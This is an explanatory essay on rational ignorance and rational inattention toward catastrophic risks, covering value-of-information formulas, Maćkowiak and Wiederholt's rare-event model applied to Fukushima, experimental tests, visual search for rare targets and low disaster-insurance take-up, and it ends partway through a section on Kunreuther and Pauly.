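# Rational Inattention and Rational Ignorance: How People Can Ignore Catastrophic Risks Without Denying Them

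## What it means to ignore a danger without denying it

Rational ignorance and rational inattention are economic explanations of why people know so little about matters that affect them. Rational ignorance means not acquiring knowledge because the time, effort or money needed to get it outweighs its expected benefit to the person. Rational inattention means choosing which available information to process, and how precisely, when processing takes effort or the capacity for it is limited. Economists mostly apply both ideas to ordinary behavior, such as shoppers not comparing every price. The ideas apply equally well to dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, where they compete with a more familiar explanation, denial. Denial means rejecting or suppressing a threat to escape the distress or duties that accepting it would bring.

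Suppose a woman agrees, when a pollster asks, that an engineered virus could kill much of humanity. She has never finished an article on the subject, could not name a precaution, and has taken none. She has affirmed the threat rather than denied it, and nothing in her answer suggests that the thought upsets her. She may have paid the subject little attention because she had better uses for her time.

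People use the word "ignore" for at least three conditions. A person may never learn about the danger. They may learn about it but not keep it in mind, so that it plays no part when they vote or choose where to live. Or they may know the facts well, think of them often, and still not act. Evidence of one condition is poor evidence of another. If most people in a poll fail a quiz about viruses, for example, we still don't know whether virologists keep masks at home.

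People can ignore a danger in these ways without any wish to hide from the truth. Taking in and assessing information requires time and mental effort, even when the information is free. A private citizen's efficacy, meaning how much her own action reduces the expected loss, is usually tiny for a pandemic or a war. Information that cannot change any of her decisions has no practical value to her, however grave its subject. The effort required most naturally explains why people don't learn about a danger or keep it in mind. Low efficacy explains why they don't act, and it also discourages learning, since there is little point in studying a danger one can do nothing about.

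### Where the idea came from

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to inform themselves. In "The Economics of Information" (1961), George Stigler assumed that a buyer keeps looking for a lower price only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of asking one more seller. Herbert Simon then treated attention, rather than information, as the scarce resource, writing in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt open their review of the field, *Rational Inattention* (2021), with that passage. Christopher Sims formalized Simon's idea mathematically in 2003.

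Richard Posner, an American judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, applied this way of thinking to asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He thought all four were getting too little attention, but he did not think the public foolish. He wrote that people's poor choices show only "that human mental capacity is limited", a line quoted in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), a review of the book by Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks. Speaking in March 2005 at Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, Posner also blamed an "imagination cost", his name for the difficulty of thinking about unfamiliar disasters. Such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously", according to RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*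 (2005).

That phrase combines two different things. Picturing something without precedent takes effort, which is an attention cost in the ordinary sense. Finding it too weird to take seriously is closer to disbelief, which can take no effort. Posner had to ration his own attention too. Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One*, his long review of the book, that Posner quickly set aside super-intelligent machines that attack or enslave humans because he thought they would need decades of further scientific advance.

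### What information is worth

Decision analysts have a precise measure of what it is worth to know something before choosing. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with the information rather than without it:

V = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *a* ranges over the available actions, U(a) is how well an action turns out, *s* ranges over the possible findings, and P(s) is the probability of each. The right-hand term is the expected result of the best action chosen without seeing the finding. The left-hand term is the average result when the person sees the finding before choosing the best action. Robert Schlaifer measured the difference between the two terms as expected money in 1959. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer measured it as expected utility in 1961, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" measured it in 1966 as the most a person should pay to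 know the finding. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes this history. The three measures agree for someone who is indifferent to risk as such.

An invented example illustrates the formula. A family owns a $400,000 house below a hillside and believes there is a 2% chance that the hillside will slide and destroy the house. A $20,000 retaining wall would save it. The family could learn for certain from a geologist's report whether the slide is coming.

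Without the report, the family does not build, because building costs $20,000 and the expected loss is only $8,000 (2% of $400,000). With the report, the family builds only if the slide is coming, so the expected cost is $400 (2% of $20,000). The report is therefore worth $7,600 ($8,000 minus $400), and the family should read it even if reading takes a week.

Now suppose that no wall could hold the slope, and that the family cannot sell the house, insure it or move. The same report has the same 2% chance of bringing the same bad news, but it is worth nothing because the family would do the same thing whether or not they read it.

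| | Wall saves the house | Wall saves half its value | Nothing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slide | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss with no wall | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected cost without the report | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected cost with the report | $400 | $4,400 | $8,000 |
| Value of the report | $7,600 | $3,600 | $0 |

The danger is the same in all three columns, and only the wall's efficacy differs. The wall costs *c* and prevents a fraction *e* of a loss L, which has probability *p*. If the 2% chance alone doesn't justify building the wall, the report is worth p(eL − c) when that number is positive and nothing otherwise. For this family, the report becomes worthless before efficacy falls to zero, because a wall that prevented less than 5% of the loss would not be worth its price even if a slide were certain.

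Weak evidence can also make a report worthless. Suppose the geologist raises the alarm for 90% of the slopes that will slide, but also for half of those that will not. An alarm then increases the family's estimate from 2% to about 3.5% and its expected loss to roughly $14,200, which is still less than the price of the wall. The family has learned something true and relevant about a threat to its home, but has no reason to act differently. Many public warnings about remote dangers are arguably like this.

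But information about a danger is rarely worth exactly zero to people who say "there's nothing I can do." They would have to be certain that nothing could help. If the family thought there was even a 10% chance that a workable wall existed, and they could find out from the same report, the report would be worth $760. The information could also change other decisions. Someone who learned that her house was doomed might move the photographs out, and someone who came to expect a global disaster within ten years might save less for retirement or choose a different career. Rational ignorance of a catastrophe therefore rests on a rough prior judgment that nothing useful will turn up, and people who haven't looked are badly placed to check that judgment.

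The same logic applies to spending on prevention. As a rule of thumb, Posner proposed dividing annual spending on a risk by the size of the loss to get the probability that the spending implies. Parson objects that the right amount depends on how well the spending works. If each 1% increase in spending cuts the probability of disaster by *α*%, the best level of spending is *α* times the remaining expected loss, so the best budget is small when *α* is small. If no available measure can reduce the probability of a risk, the best amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, even if the risk is catastrophic.

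### Why a cost changes the verdict

In an idealised setting, a reasonable person never has cause to decline free information. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that such information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will improve her choice. Leonard Savage had shown this in 1954, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

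V in the formula above is never negative, because after looking, the reasoner can still choose whatever she would have chosen without looking. For each possible finding, her best choice is therefore at least as good as the one she would have made without looking, so it is also at least as good on average across all findings. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If the aim is to maximise total income, giving each American state the tax regime that suits it best does at least as well as imposing the best single regime on all fifty.

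Good assumed that the reasoner maximises expected utility, that she updates her probabilities by conditioning on what she learns, and that looking does not alter the events she is betting on. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even under these assumptions when people cannot tell exactly what they have seen. They use the example of an unmarked clock with sixty positions. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the observer leans towards "even" exactly when the truth is "odd". If she may bet on either at 60 cents for a dollar, she does better not to look. This limits the theorem, but it seems unlikely to explain why anyone skips an article about pandemics.

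The word "free" matters far more. Ahmed and Salow stress that free information must take no time, money or forgone opportunity. If looking uses up resources worth *k*, its net value is V − k, which can be negative. When nothing can reduce the danger, V is zero and five minutes of reading have no practical benefit, though people also read about disasters out of curiosity, which the formula leaves out. When the wall works, an evening's reading is trivial compared with $7,600. Whether looking is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether protection works. The time and effort of paying attention are by themselves a weak excuse for neglecting a danger to one's own life and property, unless one thinks the danger very improbable or the subject very hard.

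Rational inattention makes this yes-or-no choice a matter of degree. In the models that Maćkowiak and colleagues review, a person can choose information of any form and precision, but greater precision takes more effort. She never spends effort telling apart two findings that would lead her to the same action. Her actions follow the facts more closely when the stakes rise or when attention takes less effort. If attention takes enough effort, or her prior opinion is strong enough, she may consider only one action, which for most dangers means carrying on as before.

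### Sensible for one, disastrous for all

Suppose 100,000 such houses stand below one mountain. Each family's expected loss is again $8,000, and a single barrier would protect everyone at a cost of $1,000 per household. The council will build it only if residents press for it. Suppose also that a day of reading and lobbying takes time worth $200 to a family and raises the chance of a barrier by 1 in 100,000. That day brings an expected gain of seven cents to the family and $7,000 to the town as a whole. If every family considers only its own interest, nobody reads anything, and the town forgoes an expected net gain of $700 million.

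None of these families has made a mistake by its own standards, but the result is terrible. "Rational" here means that a choice serves the chooser's own aims, so different aims can make a different choice rational. A family that counted its neighbours' losses as its own would gladly spend the day.

Posner saw the same problem in governments. In *Panic & predictability* (2006), a column for The Jerusalem Post written after the Indian Ocean tsunami, he estimated that a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, and that warning systems and public education would cost far less than such losses. Officials had not provided them, partly because people with many duties have "a high threshold of attention" and partly because each country hopes that another will pay. He insisted that a low probability does not rationally justify ignoring a risk. This is compatible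 with the argument above because he was writing about states, which can build warning systems, rather than individuals such as a fisherman in Aceh, who could not.

People's neglect of a danger doesn't show how likely it is, or even how likely they believe it to be. If nothing the family could do would help, the report has no value to them when the chance of a slide is 2%, and it would have none at 50%.

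### When the belief itself hurts

In the cases so far, information matters only because it improves decisions. In motivated avoidance, a person shuns information because of how knowing it would feel, or because it would remove an excuse. The belief itself gives her pleasure or pain, whatever she does with it, so even free and useful information can make her worse off.

In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count avoidance as "active" only if the person knows that the information exists and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free. They explicitly exclude inattention that merely saves mental effort. Their definition also leaves out people who don't know there is anything to learn, but it covers patients who give up money to avoid a free test result.

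Golman and colleagues see nothing inherently irrational in motivated avoidance of information that would undermine one's well-being. They think that a person at risk of an untreatable genetic disease, for example, may live more happily without the test. Such avoidance is not quite the same as denial, because the avoider can accept that the danger may be real and still prefer not to hear the details, whereas the denier rejects the threat itself.

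People who avoid information and people who are merely saving effort look alike from the outside, because both leave the article unread. Golman and colleagues describe a patient who skips an expensive medical test. She may skip it because of the cost, because she doesn't want to know the result, or both, and she may cite the cost to hide from herself and others that she doesn't want to know. How people respond when circumstances change can distinguish these motives.

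One change is to make the information easier to take in. If a clear page from a trusted source replaces a long technical report, some people who were saving effort should start to read, while those who dread the contents have no new reason to. But a failure to read the page is only weak evidence of dread, because someone who believes that nothing can be done expects no benefit from reading it and has no reason to make even a small effort.

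Making a precaution more effective gives a better test of why people ignore a danger. Someone who ignored it because nothing could be done now has a reason to learn about it. People who avoid the information will respond differently depending on their motive. Those who avoid it out of fear may also start to seek it, since a remedy makes bad news less frightening, and this makes them harder to distinguish from the first group. But someone who stays ignorant to keep an excuse should become more determined not to learn, because knowing would now oblige her to act.

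The clearest evidence that someone is avoiding information, rather than just saving effort, comes from cases where the information is free and arrives unless she acts to stop it. Someone who only wants to save effort has no reason to pay to keep it away. If it arrives, she should believe it as far as it deserves and use it in any choice it bears on. An avoider may pay to stop it or, failing that, may conveniently forget it or decline to draw the obvious conclusion, tactics that Golman and colleagues also document. Not dwelling on the news could still be a sign of either motive, since dwelling on it takes attention. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone has to pay to remain ignorant of a catastrophe, so the historical cases mostly have to be judged on less clear evidence of who looked, what looking would have required of them, and what they could have done about the danger.

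## Fukushima's emergency manual and preparation for rare events

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami knocked out all but one of its emergency diesel generators. The cooling system stopped working, fuel rods overheated, and steam and hydrogen built up inside the reactor buildings. After talking to the prime minister and to officials at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the staff decided to vent reactor Unit 1 to relieve the pressure. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting a reactor without electricity, so they improvised through the night. At about 2:30 the next afternoon, they confirmed that the pressure was falling. Shortly afterwards, a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

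*Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2014) uses this story to introduce a theory of why people prepare so little for disasters. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt stress that nobody had thought through a plan for venting without power, so TEPCO had not rejected one as too expensive. The necessary information was available, and a good plan would have cost very little to carry out. The published version of the theory, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018), calls such people "consciously unprepared". They know that the event could happen, but they have spent their limited thinking time on more likely events.

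### Measuring attention

Christopher Sims took his measure of attention from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon's entropy describes how uncertain someone is about a question. If the possible answers have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A landslide with a 2% chance has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, because the guess that it won't happen is nearly always right.

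Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal *s* reduces the entropy of an unknown *x*:

I(x; s) = H(x) − E[H(x | s)]

The weak geologist's report, which gave false alarms for half of the safe slopes, would reduce the family's 0.14 bits of uncertainty by only about 0.01 bits.

Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that Sims's 2003 paper put a fixed limit, usually written κ, on how much information a person can process, measured as mutual information. In other versions of the theory, the person chooses the signal that maximises expected utility minus λ for each unit of mutual information. Under a fixed limit, more thought about one subject means less thought about another. In the other versions, someone can think harder about everything when everything matters more, for example by giving up leisure or hiring staff.

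### Dividing attention between normal times and a rare event

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model has two regimes, normal times and a rare event. A decision maker must plan today for both, because she will have to act quickly once the event begins. Her loss in regime *j* is the squared distance between her action and the best one, multiplied by δⱼ. The damage coefficient δⱼ measures how harmful mistakes are in that regime.

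She begins with some uncertainty about the best action, with variance σⱼ². Thinking reduces the variance to Ωⱼ, and her expected loss if the regime occurs is δⱼΩⱼ. Since the regime has probability pⱼ, it contributes pⱼδⱼΩⱼ to her overall expected loss. If she devotes κⱼ bits of attention to it, then

Ωⱼ = σⱼ² · 2^(−2κⱼ)

Each bit cuts the remaining expected loss to a quarter. The bits for the rare event (κᵣ) and for normal times (κₙ) together cannot exceed her capacity κ.

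An extra bit removes three quarters of whatever loss remains, so it does the most good in the regime where the probability-weighted loss is larger. She should keep moving attention there until the two weighted losses are equal:

pᵣδᵣΩᵣ = pₙδₙΩₙ

Solving for the attention that the rare event receives gives

κᵣ = ½ [κ + ½ log₂(pᵣδᵣσᵣ² / pₙδₙσₙ²)]

If this number is negative, the rare event gets no attention, and if it exceeds κ, the rare event gets all of it.

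Suppose that a person who did no thinking would expect to lose $1 million in normal times and the same amount in a rare event, which has a probability of 0.001. With 8 bits of capacity, she gives about 1.5 bits to the rare event and 6.5 bits to normal times. Her expected loss is then about $124 in normal times and $123,000 in the rare event, roughly 1,000 times as much. Even so, her overall expected loss is about $247, compared with about $3,900 if she divided her attention equally.

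She would give the rare event no attention if she had less than about 5 bits of capacity. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt interpret TEPCO's blank page this way. An organisation that performs very well on ordinary days may therefore perform terribly in an emergency, and its good record is not evidence that it is prepared for one.

Thinking about normal times helps in an emergency only to the extent that similar actions work in both. If the best action in normal times and the best action in an emergency have a correlation of 0.5, then knowing the first perfectly still leaves 75% of the initial variance about the second. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt think the correlation is weak for a nuclear plant. They quote Goshi Hosono, a senior aide to Japan's prime minister, who told the Financial Times that TEPCO was "a company for stable times".

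A long quiet period reduces preparation further when people learn the probability from experience. In one of the paper's examples, people begin with the correct estimate that a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in each period. After 100 periods without one, they reasonably lower their estimate to 1 in 200. If a disaster then occurs, their estimate doubles to about 1 in 100. Attention therefore declines before a disaster and jumps just after it, but if nobody would survive the disaster, attention can only decline.

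### Very large losses

The example above assumed that a mistake does the same damage in both regimes, which is unrealistic for a nuclear accident. If each mistake instead does 1,000 times as much damage in the rare event, the higher damage cancels out the lower probability, and the decision maker gives 4 bits to each regime. If it did a million times as much damage, the rare event would get 6.5 of her 8 bits. Low probability alone therefore does not justify neglecting a huge loss.

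This makes the theory harder to apply to real disasters. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also use the theory to explain the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the Greek debt crisis of 2010. In their account, American officials spent almost an entire weekend planning a sale of Lehman and little time on what to do if no sale was possible. European officials worked on the terms of a loan to Greece, and Maćkowiak and Wiederholt know of no planning for an orderly default. Both groups later reversed course.

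The price of insurance against default implied that each event had about a 3% chance of happening within a year, on average over the months before the crisis. At that probability, and with equal initial uncertainty about both, officials should divide their attention equally between the rare event and normal times once mistakes in the rare event are about 32 times as harmful. A financial collapse could easily be that much worse than an ordinary week. If the officials were allocating their attention rationally, they probably did not expect to bear most of the loss themselves.

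The selection of cases is also a problem, because all three are disasters for which people turned out to be unprepared. They cannot show how often organisations prepare well for disasters that never happen, or contain an emergency so quickly that few people hear of it.

### Limited liability and following others

Limited liability caps what a decision maker can lose, whatever the total damage. Shareholders can lose their investment, and managers can lose their jobs, but neither group pays for everything that a nuclear accident destroys. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove that a cap reduces attention to a rare event even if the cap is the same in normal times as during the event, provided that it is not too low. People make larger mistakes in the situation they have thought about less, so the cap protects them more often there, which weakens their reason to think about that situation.

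The effect can be much stronger if the rare event is very destructive. If mistakes are 1,000 times as costly in the rare event and the decision maker is a company that can lose at most $1 million, then under the paper's equations the cap reduces the company's attention to the rare event from 4 bits to zero. Even with 4 bits, the expected damage would be $3.9 million, far above the cap, so most of the benefit of thinking would go to other people.

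| Rare event with probability 0.001 | Bits for the rare event | Bits for normal times | Expected damage if the rare event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, capacity of 8 bits | 1.5 | 6.5 | $123,000 |
| Equal stakes, capacity of 4 bits | 0 | 4 | $1 million |
| Mistakes 1,000 times as costly, capacity of 8 bits | 4 | 4 | $3.9 million |
| The same, with the company's loss capped at $1 million | 0 | 8 | $1 billion |

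Maćkowiak and Wiederholt then consider a social planner who can tell people how to divide their attention but cannot give them more of it. If decision makers bear all their own losses and their actions don't affect one another, the planner would leave the division as it is, even though people are badly unprepared for the rare event. If decision makers have limited liability and society bears the rest of the loss, the planner wants them to think more about the rare event, even though they will make worse decisions in normal times. In the case shown in the last row of the table, the planner would order the company to go back to 4 bits.

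They do not discuss human extinction, but one can infer from their argument how a purely selfish person would treat it. He loses his life whether a disaster kills a thousand people or everyone, so his loss from extinction is capped, just as a shareholder's losses are. He would give no more attention to a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction than to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in some other way, and he would give it less if he could do less about it. The cap is higher for anyone who cares about children, friends or strangers, but few people care so much about strangers that their personal loss grows in proportion to the number of deaths.

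Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also consider strategic complementarity, in which each person's best action depends partly on matching what others do. If other people have not thought about an emergency, their plans respond little to its facts, so someone who wants to match them has less reason to study those facts. In the example with equal stakes, attention to the rare event falls from 1.5 to 1.4 bits if the best action depends half on the facts and half on the average action of others. It falls to about 1 bit if others' actions have a weight of 80%, and to zero if the weight is above roughly 88%.

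However, complementarity only worsens an imbalance that already exists. When the disaster is 1,000 times as costly and attention is evenly divided, wanting to match others barely changes the division. In an April 2012 draft, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggested that complementarity applied to TEPCO because companies are usually punished less for failing when others fail too. By 2014 they described it as only a possible factor and gave more weight to limited liability.

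Even with complementarity, a planner may want people to think either more or less about the rare event, depending on which of two effects is larger. When people think harder about the emergency, their actions fit the facts better, which benefits others. But their actions also vary more with the facts, which makes it harder for others to match them without studying the facts too.

### When it is best to pay no attention

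In the two-regime model, people can ignore a rare event because normal times use up their available attention. Someone may also rationally ignore a danger even when nothing else competes for their attention. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, and later Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy, worked out which actions a rationally inattentive person would never consider. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the general condition, which one can apply to a simple precaution.

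Suppose that a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the loss, so *e* is the precaution's efficacy. If the danger is absent, taking the precaution leaves the person worse off by *c*. If the danger is real, it leaves her better off by eL − c. Her price of information is λ per nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If she would otherwise do nothing, her best choice is to go on doing nothing, without looking into the matter, when

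(1 − p) · exp(−c/λ) + p · exp((eL − c)/λ) ≤ 1

If attention takes extreme effort, this reduces to peL ≤ c, the condition for not taking the precaution without further information. When attention takes less effort, the exponential gives more weight to the rare case in which the precaution is very useful. An attentive person can take the precaution mostly in that case and avoid wasting money on it in the others.

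Let p = 0.01, L = $1,000, c = $10 and λ = $100. If the precaution prevents half the loss, the left side is about 2.24, so she should give the danger some attention. But she should not try to be certain whether it is real, because that would require 0.056 nats of information, which would cost her $5.60 and be worth only $4.90. Her best strategy is a rough check that leads her to take the precaution in about 94% of the cases where the danger is real and 9% of those where it isn't. After subtracting the cost of attention, she is about $1.70 better off on average than if she had ignored the danger.

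If the precaution prevents only a thousandth of the loss, the left side is about 0.90 and she should ignore the danger. Attention becomes worthwhile at an efficacy of about 24%. A larger loss can make up for lower efficacy, because only the product eL matters. At an efficacy of one in a thousand, the loss would have to exceed about $244,000. She would ignore the danger if she counted only her own $1,000 loss, but would attend to it if she also counted the equal losses of 244 other people as her own.

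When *e* is zero, L disappears from the condition. The left side is then exp(−c/λ), which is always below 1, so no loss is large enough to make attention worthwhile. This follows from the earlier point that information has no value if it cannot improve a decision, and it would hold under any other measure of the effort attention takes.

### Do people behave this way?

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students at Columbia and New York University. In each of the four experiments described in their 2018 working paper, students saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose reward depended on how many were red. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could always choose correctly, and a few did. Mistakes therefore reflected an unwillingness to spend time and effort.

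Dean and Neligh tested whether attention responds to rewards. They told 52 students that each screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and asked them which it was. A correct answer added between 5 and 95 percentage points to the chance of winning $40. Average accuracy increased from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. About 81% of the students behaved consistently with the most general form of rational inattention theory, which requires only that people use what they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate as rewards rise.

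This result is evidence against a fixed capacity limit, because people who were already using all their capacity could not have improved. The 8 bits in the earlier example are therefore best treated as a simplification. The rule about equal weighted losses does not depend on a fixed limit. If each bit takes effort instead, people still think about each regime until its weighted loss falls to the same level, unless that loss was already below it.

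Dean and Neligh found much less support for Sims's measure of the cost of attention, which is proportional to mutual information. With the cost per unit set to match the 67% accuracy at the lowest reward, the formula implies almost perfect accuracy at the highest. In 66 of 221 comparisons between reward levels, individual students' accuracy rose significantly less than the formula implies, and in only 8 did it rise significantly more. The argument that the huge loss in a catastrophe brings attention back depends on people responding strongly to higher stakes. These students responded only weakly, though none of them could win more than $40 on top of their attendance fee.

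Another experiment showed that a new option can draw attention to an old one. Students could take a safe reward or a gamble that paid slightly more if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. When there were 51, they chose the gamble only 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid a great deal if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This gave students a reason to look closely, and they chose the original gamble 56% of the time when there were 51. If people made random mistakes without adjusting their attention, adding a new option would not make them choose an existing one more often. By the same logic, an effective new precaution might lead people to notice older ones they had ignored.

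The closest test of the no-attention condition involved 54 students who knew that one of two answers had a 60%, 75% or 85% chance of being correct. Dean and Neligh used each student's earlier choices to calculate when that student should stop looking and always give the more likely answer. Of the students who should have stopped, 27% to 35% did, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. The difference is in the right direction, but most of the students who should have stopped still gave the less likely answer at least once in 50 rounds, which was enough to fail this strict test. The test also provides little evidence about dangers with a probability of one in a thousand, because even the least likely answer was correct 15% of the time.

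Dean and Neligh also found that students were more accurate when the number of red balls was further from 50, by about 3 percentage points per ball. But Sims's formula treats all distinctions as equally hard, however similar the things being compared look. The exact break-even efficacy of 24% calculated above is therefore not a reliable prediction, even if people do ignore dangers more when precautions work less well.

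In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked whether people understand their own attention well enough to manage it. They measured how much people would pay for reminders and other aids to attention. If reminders raise someone's chance of earning a bonus by 29 percentage points, each extra dollar of bonus should make the reminders worth about 29 cents more to her.

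Bronchetti and colleagues tested this on 2,306 online workers, who could earn a bonus of $3 to $12 by completing a survey two days to six weeks later. Three reminder emails increased completion by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4 and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. But for each extra dollar of bonus, workers would pay only 7 cents more for the reminders at the low bonuses and 2 cents more at the high ones. The researchers estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%.

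A further 1,465 people judged whether an image contained more correct or more incorrect sums. Shortening the list of sums raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, and making the answer more obvious raised it by 26. Each extra dollar of reward should therefore have made participants willing to pay 19 cents more for the shorter list and 26 cents more for the more obvious answer. At first, they were willing to pay only 10 cents more for the shorter list and essentially nothing more for the more obvious answer. Practice and feedback did not correct the error. The same pattern appeared among 1,373 students and alumni who were offered a planning tool for an online coding course, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out optimal behaviour.

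An emergency manual also reduces the effort of paying attention, because engineers can do the thinking in advance, without time pressure. If managers undervalue manuals as these participants undervalued reminders, they will prepare too little even by their own standards, and their neglect will not be fully rational. Expertise may help. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, examined millions of online chess moves and found that highly skilled players balanced the benefit of thinking longer about a move against the loss of time for later moves. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, and players of all kinds departed further from the ideal when they had less time.

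### Searching for rare things

People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for targets in a long series of images, a task similar to screening luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Players of a game that simulates airport screening found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

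Missing more targets when they are rare can be rational. If targets appear in 1% of images, someone who says "nothing there" without looking is right 99% of the time, so looking carefully rarely changes the answer. Rational inattention could even imply a higher miss rate than the one observed. Suppose that observers cared equally about every correct answer and that, when half the images contained a target, they raised false alarms about as often as they missed targets. Under Sims's formula, they should then have stopped looking when only 1% of images contained a target, and missed every one. They found 70% of them, so they probably cared more about finding a target than about avoiding a false alarm.

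Varying the reward is a clearer test of whether observers miss rare targets because they choose to save effort. If they do, they should find more of these targets when the reward is larger. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, gave larger rewards for rarer targets and found that people missed fewer of them and responded faster. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did, and earlier studies of reward had reached conflicting results.

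Some of the misses may not involve attention in the economic sense. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that observers respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can often correct a miss if allowed to change their answer. People also have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over their tendency to overlook rare things, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only short periods with many targets and feedback on performance helped. Those periods also produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Telling inspectors that a rare danger is important may therefore do little by itself, even if they believe it.

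### What TEPCO had been told

People at TEPCO already knew that a huge tsunami was possible. In 869, the Jogan earthquake knocked down a castle in the same region and sent a wave more than two miles inland. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt report that this earthquake came up in June 2009 at a meeting of a commission evaluating the safety of Fukushima Dai-ichi, with several TEPCO officials present. They mention the meeting to show that the disaster was conceivable, though improbable.

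The meeting also weakens their explanation, because the officials had already received the warning and the effort of finding it cannot account for what they did next. A company that was only saving effort should have raised its estimate of the risk and thought harder about the consequences. Yet 21 months later, the manual still had no instructions for venting a reactor without electricity.

One can still defend the theory as an explanation of the manual. Someone who had heard about a medieval tsunami would also have had to work out that a wave could disable the generators, that the reactors would overheat, and that someone would have to open the vents without power. Each step takes thought, and Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model this kind of thinking.

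A company can pay people to plan for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, $20,000 spent on an engineer's time pays for itself in expected savings within a year if the resulting plan would reduce the damage by $20 million. A shortage of attention is therefore a weak explanation for poor preparation by a company that would bear the whole cost of a nuclear accident. It is more plausible under limited liability, since TEPCO's managers and shareholders could expect other people to bear much of the damage.

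Limited liability, however, works through incentives, and incentives can lead people to set aside a warning they understand. Taking the tsunami risk seriously might have obliged TEPCO to pay for new defences or to admit that the plant was less safe than people believed. A company in that position has a reason to leave a warning unexamined even when examining it would take little effort. A regulator that has come to share the company's interests, a problem known as regulatory capture, has little reason to insist on an examination. The blank page in the manual is compatible with all these explanations, but the 2009 warning makes it harder to blame scarce attention alone.

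## Households that do not insure against floods and earthquakes

A homeowner cannot stop an earthquake, but she can buy a policy that pays to rebuild her house. She doesn't need a government to act first, and if she has no policy, she bears most of the loss. Low efficacy therefore cannot explain why so many households are uninsured, and limited liability, which complicated the Fukushima case, explains much less here. The effort of learning about the danger and the policy is a natural explanation, though there are several competing ones.

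In 2025, only 15.2% of homeowners' policies in California included earthquake cover, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*. Owners who had it paid an average of $1,440 for the year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimates that about 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Many of the rest live on high ground and have little reason to buy it, but take-up can be even lower where floods are a real danger. *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* (Araullo, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of households had flood insurance in some of the communities that floods hit hardest in 2025.

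### When looking is not worth the trouble

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly argue in *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) that people often fail to buy disaster insurance, even at favourable prices, because finding out the probability of a rare event takes effort. In a version of their model from an earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), a household knows how much it would lose in a disaster, but not the probability *p* or the premium *z* per dollar of cover. Insurers know *p* and charge z = p(1 + λ), where λ covers their expenses and profit. The household can learn both numbers by paying a fixed search cost S, which includes the value of its time.

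The household can ignore insurance, search and then decide, or buy immediately from whichever insurer it contacts. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given its initial beliefs about the probability and the price.

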